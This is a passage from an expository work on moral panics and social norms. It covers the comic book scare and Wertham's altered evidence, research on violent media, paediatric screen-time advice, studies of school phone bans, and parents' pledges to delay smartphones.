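William DeJong, Winsten's co-author on the student survey, had earlier been one of the campaign's critics. In *The role of designated driver programs in the prevention of alcohol-impaired driving*, DeJong and Wallack (1992) complained that the attention broadcasters and the alcohol industry gave to the designated driver had distracted many health advocates and policymakers from measures such as higher taxes, advertising reform and sobriety checkpoints. They also pointed out that most deaths from alcohol don't happen on the road. Their complaint is hard to test. Congress later pressed the states to adopt the 0.08 per cent limit, so the campaign evidently didn't end political support for stricter laws. But the federal tax on beer hasn't risen since 1991, and a higher tax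 would affect people who drink alone as well as those who go out with friends.

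## Comic books, television and video games: alarms about children's media

Cigarettes, heavy drinking in pregnancy and drunk driving do serious harm. Adults have campaigned about as hard against what children read, watch and play as against these dangers, usually with much less evidence. The American campaign against comic books is especially well documented, partly because its best-known leader kept his case notes.

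### Ten-cent horror

American comic books cost ten cents in the early 1950s, so children could buy them without asking anyone. The U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimates that average monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. About a fifth of the comics dealt with crime and horror. In one story that disturbed the senators, a woman kills her alcoholic husband with an axe, puts the pieces of his body into his liquor bottles and returns them to the bootlegger for a refund.

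Teachers were the first to object, according to the comics historian Amy Kiste Nyberg. They thought comics spoiled children's reading, and they disliked losing control over what children read for pleasure. Churches and civic groups complained about scantily clad women and glamorous villains. After the Second World War, when Americans were worried about juvenile delinquency, psychiatrists joined in. The best known was Fredric Wertham of New York, who argued that children imitated what they saw in comics and became hardened to violence. In 1948 he called for a ban on sales to children under 16 and, according to History Matters' *Violent Death in Every Form Imaginable*, claimed that all the delinquent children he had studied read comics.

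Market surveys found that more than 90 per cent of children read comics, so nearly all of Wertham's delinquents would have been readers even if comics had no effect. He needed to compare them with children who weren't delinquent, as Doll and Hill had compared patients with and without lung cancer.

Frederic Thrasher, a professor who studied delinquency, pointed out in 1949 that Wertham relied on a selected group of extreme cases. Thrasher concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence on whether comics led to delinquency. Wertham later said he had studied thousands of children and used comparison groups, but he never published the statistics.

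Fredric Wertham's *Seduction of the Innocent* came out in April 1954, with no citations or bibliography. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in The New York Times as "a most commendable use of the professional mind", and the National Education Association named it book of the year.

### The hearings and the code

A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency opened hearings on comics in New York two days after Wertham's book was published. The book can't have prompted the hearings by itself, but Wertham had been campaigning for six years and parents had sent the senators a great deal of mail. Senator Estes Kefauver pressed William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, about a cover showing a severed head and a bloody axe. Gaines said it was in good taste for a horror comic, and the exchange made the front page of The New York Times. Gaines had also printed a page suggesting that people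 who complained about comics at parents' meetings were Communist dupes.

According to the subcommittee's report, most of the experts thought that crime and horror comics were unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent, though some thought they might encourage a child who was already in trouble. The senators asked for large studies that would follow children for several years, and they flatly rejected government censorship. But they didn't think publishers were entitled to wait for proof of harm, and said the country "cannot afford the calculated risk" of selling such comics to children. They warned that if the industry didn't regulate itself, somebody else would find a way to regulate it.

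Parents also had trouble finding neutral advice. The Child Study Association, which reviewed comics for them, took donations from National Comics, a major publisher that also paid one of the association's staff as a consultant. The senators said the association should have disclosed the money, though they didn't show that it had changed the reviews.

Publishers had already tried regulating themselves in 1948, but the dozen that joined an association produced only a third of all comics. The association had stopped checking comics by 1950, though its remaining members kept printing its seal of approval on their covers. The second attempt, in October 1954, was much stricter. Its 41 provisions banned horror comics, required respect for parents and government, and discouraged slang.

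The new code succeeded because most wholesalers refused to handle comics without its seal. Newsagents couldn't read all the hundreds of titles they stocked, and parents might never see what their children bought, but publishers needed wholesalers to reach most of their customers. Dell, which published mainly for young children, was one of the few firms that could do without the seal. Gaines first refused to join, then gave in, and left in October 1955 after a dispute over a story. He closed his comics business and concentrated on the humour magazine *Mad*.

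Several other publishers went out of business in the 1950s. Nyberg attributes this partly to the code, but also to distribution problems and to television, which took many of their readers. Nobody measured whether the code reduced delinquency. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) points out that teenage aggression remained a problem and that politicians later blamed it on newer media.

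The code's clearer effect was to reinforce the belief that comics were for children, because it approved only stories suitable for the youngest readers. This made it hard for publishers to sell anything more ambitious. Publishers relaxed the rules in 1971, around the time Marvel published a Spider-Man story about drug abuse without the code's seal. Specialist shops later let publishers bypass the wholesalers. Marvel left the scheme in 2001, and the last two participating publishers, DC and Archie, dropped the seal in 2011, more than fifty years after the alarm had died down.

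### What Wertham changed

In 2010 the Library of Congress made Wertham's papers widely available. Carol Tilley, who teaches librarianship at the University of Illinois, went to look for the letters from librarians that he had mentioned in his book. Tilley (2013) recalls having no great interest in Wertham himself. She found perhaps a dozen, but also noticed that children's words in his notes didn't match the quotations in his book.

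The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes several of the changes Wertham made between his notes and his book. Wertham linked a 13-year-old boy's sexual abuse of another boy to *Batman*, but his notes show that the 13-year-old preferred *Superman* and war comics and that the other boy had previously assaulted him. A 15-year-old named Carlisle told Wertham that a crime comic explained how to commit burglaries. In the book, Carlisle's remarks seem to come from five different boys, and Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that films had also taught him about robbery.

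Wertham blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old called Dorothy, but didn't mention that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. She was a colleague's patient, and he had never met her. In a 2012 article, Tilley reported these findings and concluded that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence" (quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*).

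Nyberg thinks it unfair to ridicule Wertham as a failed social scientist, because he was a psychiatrist who drew on his patients' lives, including their reading. That defence would be reasonable if he had reported his cases accurately, but he altered them. This was among the most serious faults his work could have had, because the cases were his evidence and his readers could not check them.

His alterations mean that the book gave its readers little reason to believe its claims, but they don't show that comics were harmless. The long-term studies that the senators wanted might have found some effect on some children. The senators couldn't have known about the alterations in 1954, though they did know about Thrasher's objections.

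### Television and violent games

By the late 1960s Americans were worried about violence on television. A government task force concluded that it was "one major contributory factor" in the country's violence. Orben notes that an important earlier study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues in Britain had not found that television made children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effects just because the research lacked straightforward statistical proof.

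In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical bodies declared that well over 1,000 studies "point overwhelmingly to a causal connection" between media violence and aggression in some children. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman, whose review the film industry funded, found only about 200 separate studies and thought that fewer than half supported the claim. The disagreement was partly about what counts as aggression. In a laboratory, researchers may record how hard a child hits a doll or how loud a noise a student inflicts on a stranger. An effect on either measure does not establish an effect on assault or murder.

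In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the law took effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Because games are a form of speech, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. The majority held that studies did not prove that violent games cause minors to act aggressively, and that any effects were small and no different from those of other media. The majority also doubted that California was really trying to prevent the harm it described, because the state had not restricted Saturday morning cartoons.

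In his opinion for the Court, Justice Antonin Scalia also pointed out how violent respectable children's books are. Cinderella's stepsisters have their eyes pecked out, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor. In 1954, about 200 children wrote to the Senate subcommittee to defend their comics, and some made the same argument, citing fairy tales and Shakespeare.

The justices were more divided than the vote shows. The New Atlantis (2011) highlights Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion, in which he agreed that the law should be struck down but questioned whether games are just like earlier media. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer thought the research was good enough for a legislature to act on.

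The researchers were divided too. Sacks, Bushman and Anderson compared the experts who had signed briefs on each side in *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* and argued that California's were better qualified. But Bushman and Anderson had produced much of the research in dispute, and a long list of publications doesn't make a finding correct.

Later research suggests that violent games have a small effect on aggression or none. In 2018 Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people. Those who played violent games more often became slightly more physically aggressive. After the researchers adjusted for earlier aggression and other factors, the standardised effect was about 0.08, which explains well under 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. The following year Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of about 1,000 British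 teenagers. They had committed to their method of analysis in advance, and they found no link between violent games and aggression. The American Psychological Association said in 2020 that violent games were associated with behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but that there wasn't enough evidence to blame them for violence.

### Paediatricians' advice on screen time

The American Academy of Pediatrics has also tried to change what parents do at home. In 1999 it urged them to keep children under two away from television, and two years later it recommended that older children watch no more than one to two hours of good programmes a day. Hardly anyone had studied babies and television at the time, so the academy relied mainly on research showing that babies need to interact with people, and reasoned that television would be a poor substitute. The advice was precautionary, much like telling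 pregnant women not to drink at all.

Most parents didn't follow it. Frederick Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 families in Minnesota and Washington State. They reported in 2007 that 40 per cent of babies regularly watched television or videos by three months of age, and 90 per cent by the age of two.

In 2016 the academy relaxed the rule for the youngest children, allowing video calls at any age and some good programmes, watched with a parent, from about 18 months. It recommended at most an hour a day for children aged two to five, and told parents of older children to set consistent limits but did not specify a number of hours. By then it had more evidence, including experiments in which toddlers learned less from a video than from a person in the room, and studies that linked heavy viewing to poor sleep and delayed language. These viewing studies were mostly correlational,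 and poor sleep may lead to more viewing if tired parents turn on the television more often.

Compliance with screen-time guidelines remained low. In 2022, Brae Anne McArthur and colleagues combined 63 studies from several countries and found that about 25 per cent of children under two had no screen time, while 36 per cent of those aged two to five had an hour a day or less. Most of the figures came from parents, who may well have underestimated their children's screen time.

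By comparison, only about one in seven pregnant Americans reports drinking in the past month. Doctors give both kinds of advice to protect children, but television has a practical use for parents that drinking during pregnancy lacks, since it can keep a toddler quiet while they cook dinner. Parents also see other people's children using tablets in restaurants and on trains. They may believe that doctors disapprove and still conclude that nearly every parent allows screens. In that case, the injunctive norm discourages screen use while the descriptive norm encourages it.

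The American Academy of Pediatrics' current policy, published in January 2026, gives less weight to hours of screen time. *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and Milkovich, 2026) argues that individual behaviour and screen limits are only part of the problem, and makes recommendations to companies and governments as well as families. The academy says that most platforms are designed to increase engagement and profit, not to support children's development (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026). The guidance draws on hundreds of studies, according to *New report says screen time limits for children are no longer enough* (Beauchamp, 2026).

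Libby Milkovich, who co-wrote the policy, said in an interview for *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens, More on Family Time* (Coffey, 2026) that the older advice was "created around research on TV viewing" and was hard to apply to what children do now. An hour of video calls with a grandmother counts as the same amount of screen time as an hour of short clips chosen by an algorithm.

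Mount Sinai's *Meet the Digital Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that doctors talk to families about five things: the child, the content, how the child calms down, what media use is crowding out, and communication. This probably fits the evidence better than a daily limit, but it will be harder to turn into a norm because it doesn't specify when a child should stop watching. A babysitter can remember "an hour a day", and a parent can quote it to a grandfather who keeps switching on the television.

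### Why research starts again with each device

Orben argues that alarms about technology follow a cycle. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared these children to alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940, so parents had little time to get used to them. Few parents today would object to a child listening to radio plays.

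The cycle has four stages. First, a new device takes up more of children's time, and adults link it to something they already fear, such as crime or depression. Next, politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective and requires little of them, and they ask scientists for answers. Scientists then study the device almost from scratch. Before they can answer many questions, a newer device arrives, and the public, the politicians and the funding move on to it.

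The third stage explains most of the waste. Researchers have no shared theory of how media affect children, so they have no general claim to test on television and then refine on phones. They begin by asking whether the whole device harms children in general. After some years they find that the answer depends on the child, the content and why the child is using it, and that unhappy or aggressive children may seek out certain media. Film researchers had reached some of these questions by 1933 and radio researchers by 1941, but researchers in each new field have had to rediscover them.

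Orben uses a related argument from the philosopher David Collingridge to explain why policy comes too late. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, schools, businesses and families depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Orben suggests that governments act early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results and revise their rules. She wants researchers to study specific uses by specific groups, and to report how large an effect is and how long it lasts.

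Orben's account describes research on comics, television and games well. It fits the academy's screen-time advice less well, because paediatricians did carry over what they had learned about television and found that it didn't transfer easily to phones. A shared theory might have helped them predict which findings would transfer, but Orben concedes that building one would be a momentous task, and funders mostly want answers about the latest device.

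### When the alarm is right

The argument over smartphones and teenagers' mental health has to be settled with evidence about smartphones. People who dismiss a new worry about children often cite the old ones about novels, radio and comics. If those alarms rested on anecdotes and loose correlations and came to little, a new alarm based on similar evidence does deserve some initial doubt. But people who compile these lists tend to choose examples that now sound silly. One could as easily list the warranted alarms about cigarettes, leaded petrol and drunk driving, and neither list would show whether the next alarm is justified.

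An alarm that fades was not necessarily false. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. Fear of television would therefore have declined as the first generation of viewers became parents, whether or not television did any harm.

The label "moral panic" is difficult to apply at the time, because it compares the public's alarm with the evidence of a threat, and early on there may be little evidence. The comics scare fits the term well, because the evidence was poor, critics had explained why, and publishers still had to censor a whole medium. The alarm about violent games fits partly, because the games may have a small effect but some people made very large claims. The activists who demanded smoking bans in 1975 also went beyond the evidence they had and could have been accused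 of a moral panic, but they turned out to be right that second-hand smoke was dangerous.

Some media effects have proved real as well. In 2003 Madeline Dalton and colleagues reported on more than 2,600 American adolescents who had never smoked when the study began. Over the next year or two, the quarter who had seen the most smoking in films were nearly three times as likely to try smoking as the quarter who had seen the least, after adjustment for other differences. By 2012 the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking in films causes young people to start.

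News coverage of suicide can also lead to further deaths. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in a 2020 review that suicides rose by about 13 per cent in the month or two after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. In both cases, researchers had linked one kind of content to one kind of behaviour, a link that is much easier to test than the general claim that comics or screens are bad for children.

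## Phone bans in schools

Laws restricting phones at school spread across American states much faster than smoke-free laws had. Florida passed the first in May 2023. Two years later, PBS counted 26 states with such laws, 17 of which had acted since January. *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024), a regularly updated tally, listed 40 states and the District of Columbia by October 2026.

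A policy analyst told Education Week (2025) that Florida had prompted other states to act, and that Republicans and Democrats were both sponsoring bills, which is unusual in education. It probably helped that pupils can't vote and that phone companies lose very little when pupils put their phones away for seven hours. Research played a small part, because there was hardly any from the United States. The economist David Figlio, who was studying Florida's law, described the evidence as "largely people's hunches" (Chalkbeat, *A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025).

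State laws on phones in schools vary widely. *New Report Card Grades States on Laws Banning Phones in Schools* (Coffey, 2026) reports that only two of 40 states, North Dakota and Rhode Island, earned an A. Both require pupils to store phones out of reach all day. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 Gallup survey that asked pupils about the rules at their own schools. Thirty-nine per cent said phones had to stay away all day, 48 per cent said they could use them at lunch or between lessons, and 13 per cent knew of no school-wide limit. Yet two-thirds of principals had told the research organisation RAND that their schools had an all-day ban. The two surveys covered different schools, but some of these bans are probably poorly enforced.

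France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, five years before Florida acted. In the United Kingdom, 90 per cent of secondary schools now restrict them, according to *Lockable Smartphone Pouches in Northern Ireland Post Primary Schools* (Carter, John and colleagues, 2026). The Northern Irish government has so far only advised schools to restrict phones, so legislation isn't always necessary.

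### What a school can do that a family can't

When a parent keeps a 13-year-old's phone at home for the day, how much the child misses out depends on what other parents do. The child is left out if everyone else at lunch is arranging the weekend in a group chat, but not if nobody has a phone. As in the colour experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, whoever changes first faces the largest penalty. A head teacher can spare every family that penalty by changing the rule for the whole school at once.

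A ban also changes the social meaning of not having a phone. Where most pupils carry one, classmates may assume that a pupil without one has parents who are strict or short of money. Under a ban they can't infer anything from it, just as a taxi driver can't take a passenger's seat belt as an insult when the law requires it.

Teachers also have a coordination problem. If each of them decides what to do about phones, the strict ones spend lesson time arguing with pupils and become unpopular for it. Lockable pouches relieve teachers of most of this policing. Allcott and colleagues asked teachers at some of the schools that had adopted pouches about the earlier rules. About 62 per cent of those schools had let pupils keep their phones as long as the phones stayed out of sight, and 23 per cent had had no formal policy.

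However, a school can coordinate students' phone use only while they are at school, and group chats resume after the last lesson. Some parents also want to reach their children during the day, particularly in an emergency, and a ban prevents this unless the school arranges another way.

### The study of lockable pouches

The largest study of a strict ban so far is a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Allcott and colleagues. It covers the use of fabric pouches with magnetic locks, made by the company Yondr. Pupils lock their phones in the pouches when they arrive and keep the pouches with them until staff allow them to be opened at the end of the day.

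Yondr gave the researchers records of 4,607 public schools that had bought its pouches since 2014. The main comparisons use schools that adopted the pouches in the academic years ending in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The test score comparisons include 1,777 of these schools and nearly 43,000 others.

Fifty-eight per cent of the adopters were in cities, compared with 27 per cent of the other schools, and the adopters' pupils had much lower scores to begin with. The researchers therefore gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters in size, location, poverty and racial make-up. They then used difference-in-differences, as Subbaraman and colleagues did for state alcohol policies. Before adoption, the two groups' test scores had followed similar paths. The researchers also pre-registered the study, publishing their main outcomes and methods before estimating any effects, which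 made it harder to pick out whichever results looked best.

The researchers first checked whether the pouches kept pupils off their phones. They used location signals that a data company, Advan, collects from apps on about 35 million American phones. They counted the signals sent from school buildings during lessons and subtracted the signals sent at night and on weekends. By the third year, the resulting figure had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. Pupils' phone use probably fell by more, because the count includes teachers' phones and a phone can still send signals from inside a pouch.

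Teachers reported a much bigger change, with the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons dropping from 61 to 13 per cent. But they were recalling the earlier figure, and teachers at schools without pouches also reported a drop, of 25 percentage points. A milder rule might have achieved part of the improvement.

The average effect of the phone pouches on test scores was close to zero, at −0.002 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.008. A gain of 0.01 would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.4th. In high schools, maths scores rose by 0.024, or about one percentile. In middle schools, which mostly teach 11- to 14-year-olds, overall scores fell by about half that amount.

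The researchers suggest that younger pupils have less self-control and may find other ways to disrupt a lesson. Phone activity also fell less in middle schools, where phones had been less of a problem. In an earlier survey, 33 per cent of middle school teachers called phone distraction a major problem, compared with 72 per cent in high schools. Middle schools may therefore have all the trouble of enforcing a ban but benefit less from it. These explanations are guesses, as the researchers acknowledge.

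Attendance did not improve either. It averaged about 93 per cent, and the study ruled out a rise of more than 0.06 percentage points. The study also found no clear change in how likely pupils thought online bullying was, and no sign that they paid more attention in class, although the attention data were weak.

Suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year of the ban, and the increase then faded. Some of the rise may have come from punishing pupils who broke the new rule, and some from pupils bothering one another when they would previously have been on their phones.

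Pupils' wellbeing fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the first year of a phone ban, but by the third year it was 0.16 above its starting point. An earlier experiment found that wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations among adults who gave up Facebook for four weeks. The improvement by the third year is the most hopeful result in the study of school bans. In *National study of school cell phone bans shows benefits are not immediate*, Zaske (2026) presents it as the result of schools adjusting. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, suggests that pupils may be talking and playing more at lunch.

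But the dip and the recovery come largely from different schools. Schools that adopted pouches in 2022–23 saw little change at first and an improvement later, while those that adopted them in 2024–25 saw a sharp fall. The later adopters may well recover, but their later results aren't known yet. The wellbeing data also cover only a small fraction of the schools, because they come from surveys that districts chose to run.

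### Florida's gains

*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It studies one of the ten largest school districts in the United States, which went further than Florida's 2023 law by requiring pupils to keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day. After a grace period of about a month, pupils who broke the rule could be suspended.

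Every school in the district had the ban, so Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools where pupils had used phones most with the third where they had used them least. Any effect of the ban should have been larger in the high-use schools. They estimated pupils' use by taking the number of phones active in a school on a normal day and subtracting the number active on days when only staff came in.

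In the second year, spring test scores rose by 1.1 percentiles more in the high-use schools than in the low-use ones. Across the three tests pupils took each year, the difference was 0.6 percentiles. The spring gains were not significant for girls or for elementary schools. Pupils in high-use schools also had fewer unexcused absences, and a rough calculation suggests that better attendance could explain nearly half the gain in middle and high schools.

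In its first year, the ban raised suspensions by 12 per cent in the high-use schools relative to the others. Among Black pupils, in-school suspensions rose by about 30 per cent, while White and Hispanic pupils saw no significant change. The difference had mostly disappeared by the second year, although out-of-school suspensions stayed higher in middle and high schools. The records can't show whether Black pupils broke the rule more often or teachers punished them more readily for it.

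### A third American study

In November 2026 a Harvard-led team published *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools, most of which had no pouches. The team had each pupil's scores on the same test in autumn and spring, whereas Allcott and colleagues had only school averages from many different state tests. They found that pouches increased annual growth in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations. Pupils who started the year with low scores did not gain more than others, but fewer pupils had large losses in reading.

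The researchers describe this as one to two extra weeks of teaching a year, or about half the annual decline in American scores before the pandemic. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) gives the combined estimate as 0.0087 and notes that education researchers usually consider an effect ten times that size small. Both descriptions are accurate. Because a pouch costs about $25, Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, considers it better value than tutoring, which achieves far more but costs thousands of dollars a pupil.

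The more important disagreement is about whether the gains accumulate from year to year. If pupils gained 0.0087 standard deviations every year, those who spent seven years in schools with pouches would finish about 0.06 ahead. Burland and colleagues found that the gains continued beyond the first year, but few schools have had pouches for long. Thomas Dee, who worked on the earlier pouch study, says in ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) that he hopes they are right but isn't comfortable projecting so far from small estimates. His own study found no sign that the benefit grew over three years.

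Burland and colleagues also studied the state laws that took effect in 2025–26 and found gains of 0.015 in reading under all-day bans and 0.019 in maths under lesson-only bans. They don't put much weight on these figures, because scores in states with and without bans were already following different trends before the laws took effect.

### England and the reasons for disagreement

The best-known evidence for bans is a 2016 study by Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy, which compared exam results at 91 schools in four English cities before and after each school restricted phones. Results improved by about 0.06 standard deviations on average and by about 0.14 for the weakest fifth of pupils, while the strongest pupils gained nothing. Fortune (2026) reports the average gain as a 6.4 per cent rise in test scores, which makes it sound much larger than it was, because the figure is 6.4 per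 cent of one standard deviation. A study of similar bans in Sweden found no academic effect, but research in Norway, Spain and Rio de Janeiro has found some gains.

The table puts the English and American estimates in the same unit. The figure for Florida is an approximate conversion from percentiles.

| Study | What it compared | Effect on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Beland and Murphy | English schools before and after a ban, up to 2012 | +0.06 |
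| Figlio and Özek | High-use and low-use schools under one ban | +0.03 in the second year |
| Burland and colleagues | Schools with pouches and similar schools | +0.01 a year |
| Allcott and colleagues | Schools with pouches and similar schools | About 0 |

These studies address different questions. Allcott and colleagues compared schools that adopted pouches with schools that mostly had some weaker rule already. If those weaker rules helped, the comparison would miss that benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because teachers said that most pupils still used their phones in class under the old rules.

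Figlio and Özek measured how much larger a ban's effect was in schools with high phone use than in schools with low use. The low-use schools probably benefited too, in which case this figure understates the full effect. But high-use schools were more often middle and high schools, so anything else that helped older pupils in 2024–25 could have looked like an effect of the ban. The researchers got similar results when they compared schools with pupils of similar ages, but their study covers only one district, while the pouch study covers the country.

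Classroom technology has also changed since 2012, when the English study ends. A pupil without a phone then probably had no other screen on the desk. Many pupils now have a school laptop, and Dee suspects that some use it for the same distractions. Florida's law also made districts block social media on school internet connections, which may have prevented this and could help explain why the gains there were larger.

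Differences of this size don't support strong conclusions. Apart from the gain for the weakest English pupils, all these effects are small, and nobody has found that a phone ban greatly changes a school's results.

### Whether the norm follows pupils home

Bans seem to change what pupils regard as normal at school. Nine Northern Irish schools introduced phone pouches in 2025–26, and Carter and colleagues ran focus groups in eight of them. They report that pupils came to see using a phone at school as unacceptable, complied more and talked to one another more. Younger pupils accepted the rule more readily than older ones. The schools had volunteered and there were no control schools, so the pilot can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The psychologist Jean Twenge told ABC News that many bans aren't enforced, and some American teenagers lock away an old handset or a phone-shaped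 rock instead of their current phone.

There is much less reason to think that the new norm reaches beyond school. In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, 20 that banned recreational phone use and 10 that allowed it. Pupils at schools with bans spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total use over the day wasn't significantly lower, and their mental wellbeing was no better. The study compared pupils at only one point in time, so the schools with bans may have had more troubled pupils to begin with, but the phone-use result is what one would expect if pupils made up the time in the evening.

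Workplace smoking bans did better than school phone bans, since they appear to have led some smokers to quit altogether. Getting through a workday without a cigarette takes a smoker partway to quitting, but pupils who go a school day without a phone still have a reason to use it afterwards, because their friends are all on theirs.

Public attitudes may also affect how well school bans work. Dee suggested to Education Week (2026) that bans may work better as people grow more worried about phones, because pupils and parents will see the rule as being in their own interest. Test scores partly support this, as schools that adopted pouches in 2024–25 did slightly better in their first year than earlier adopters. But wellbeing dipped more at the later adopters, although a smaller dip would be expected if pupils had come to welcome the rule.

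### What pupils, parents and teachers think

In the Gallup survey, about 1,800 pairs of parents and children imagined that their school required students to keep their phones in lockable pouches all day. On a scale from −1 for opposition to +1 for support, parents averaged 0.37 and children −0.35. Parents expected pouches to improve mental health most and test scores least. Children opposed the pouches even though they expected small improvements in test scores, friendships and mental health.

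That is hard to reconcile with one popular argument for bans, which holds that phones are a collective trap because each person uses one because others do, although many would prefer that nobody did. Pupils in such a trap should welcome a rule that frees everyone at once. Some may, and others may object to the pouch rather than the ban, but many teenagers evidently like having their phones at school. The survey also asked pupils for their own opinions, not what they thought their classmates believed, so it can't show whether there is pluralistic ignorance, with pupils privately welcoming a ban but assuming that everyone else would hate it.

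Teachers are the most enthusiastic about phone bans. They have the most to gain, because they no longer have to confiscate phones or compete with them for students' attention. At schools that adopted pouches, the share of teachers satisfied with the phone policy rose from 26 to 75 per cent, twice the increase at other schools. In a survey by the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, 83 per cent of members supported all-day bans.

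The adults who enforce the norm believe in it, though many of the children who follow it don't. Adult support is enough to maintain a rule inside a school, where teachers are present and can punish students, but it is a weak basis for changing what teenagers do among themselves.

### Keeping the rule, missing the promises

Politicians promised that phone bans would do more than quiet classrooms. A Georgia legislator quoted by PBS described that state's ban as "a mental health bill" and "a public safety bill". Strict bans have done well at getting pupils to put their phones away, but there is little evidence so far that bans have delivered the wider benefits politicians promised. Jason Baron, another of the pouch researchers, told Fortune that pouches seem to work very well for a school that wants children off their phones, but that a school hoping for better test scores won't see much in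 the first three years.

City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?* argues that less phone use in class is enough to justify a ban. That seems right, because a school doesn't need a randomised trial to stop pupils from playing cards during lessons, and teachers' relief is worth something even if exam results stay the same. A ban can therefore succeed as a norm even if it fails to do most of what its sponsors said it would.

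The modest aim of calmer lessons limits the expense and harm a school should accept from a phone ban. Twenty-five dollars a pupil is cheap, but a jump in suspensions would be hard to justify, particularly if it falls mainly on Black pupils. Exaggerated promises about test scores could also undermine the ban, if a later legislature decides that it failed because scores never rose.

Another risk is that a popular measure like a phone ban will distract people from a larger problem. DeJong and Wallack saw a similar risk in the designated driver. Dee thinks the results of bans may be disappointing partly because the harm comes from what children do on their phones after school. If so, school rules cannot prevent that harm, and parents or measures such as age limits for social media would have to.

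## Parents' agreements and legal age limits for smartphones and social media

Teenagers' phone use after school depends largely on what their friends do and what their parents allow. To change this, some parents have signed pledges with other families at the same school, and some governments have set a minimum age for social media accounts. Supporters of both measures usually describe social media as a collective trap that people stay in because others do. If they are right, a large group of families acting together could do much more than one family can alone.

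### What students would pay for everyone to leave

The best evidence for such a trap comes from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked students what using TikTok or Instagram was worth to them, and then what the apps' existence on their campus was worth to them.

First, each student named the payment they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. The economists told them that a computer would later pick an amount at random, and that they would get the offer only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. This gave students a reason to be honest, because anyone who asked for too much might miss an offer they would have liked. Next, the students named a price for deactivating their account if other participants at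 their university were also asked to do so. Finally, they valued a deactivation that covered every participant at their university, including themselves. The table gives the average answers for users of each app, from *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted to receive $55 | Wanted to receive $47 |
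| Leaving while others are also asked to | Wanted to receive $39 | Wanted to receive $37 |
| All participants leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row suggests that much of the high value students place on these apps in the first row is protection from being left out. As more of someone's friends join an app, staying off it becomes lonelier, until joining is the better choice even for a person who was happier before the app existed. Among users who wanted a world without Instagram, 76 per cent said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out, compared with 40 per cent for TikTok. Students who didn't use the apps would pay more than users would to have everyone leave, which is hard to explain unless other people's use makes non-users worse off. Only 5 per cent wanted to live in a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the economists included for comparison.

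Participants' views varied considerably. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid something for a joint four-week break, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. A student with exams coming up, for example, might want everyone off TikTok for a month and back on it afterwards. All the participants were adults, and younger teenagers may feel differently, as the pupils who opposed phone pouches in the Gallup survey evidently did. Some of the economists have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea.

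### How a parents' pledge works

Parents can be trapped too, if each of them buys a smartphone earlier than they would like so that their child isn't left out.

A group of parents in Austin, Texas, started Wait Until 8th in 2017 to get parents to delay smartphones together. Parents promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when American pupils are about 14. Basic phones for calls and texts are allowed. The promise takes effect only when ten families from the same grade at the same school have signed, and the organisation then tells them who the others are. A parent who signs first is therefore not committed to delaying alone.

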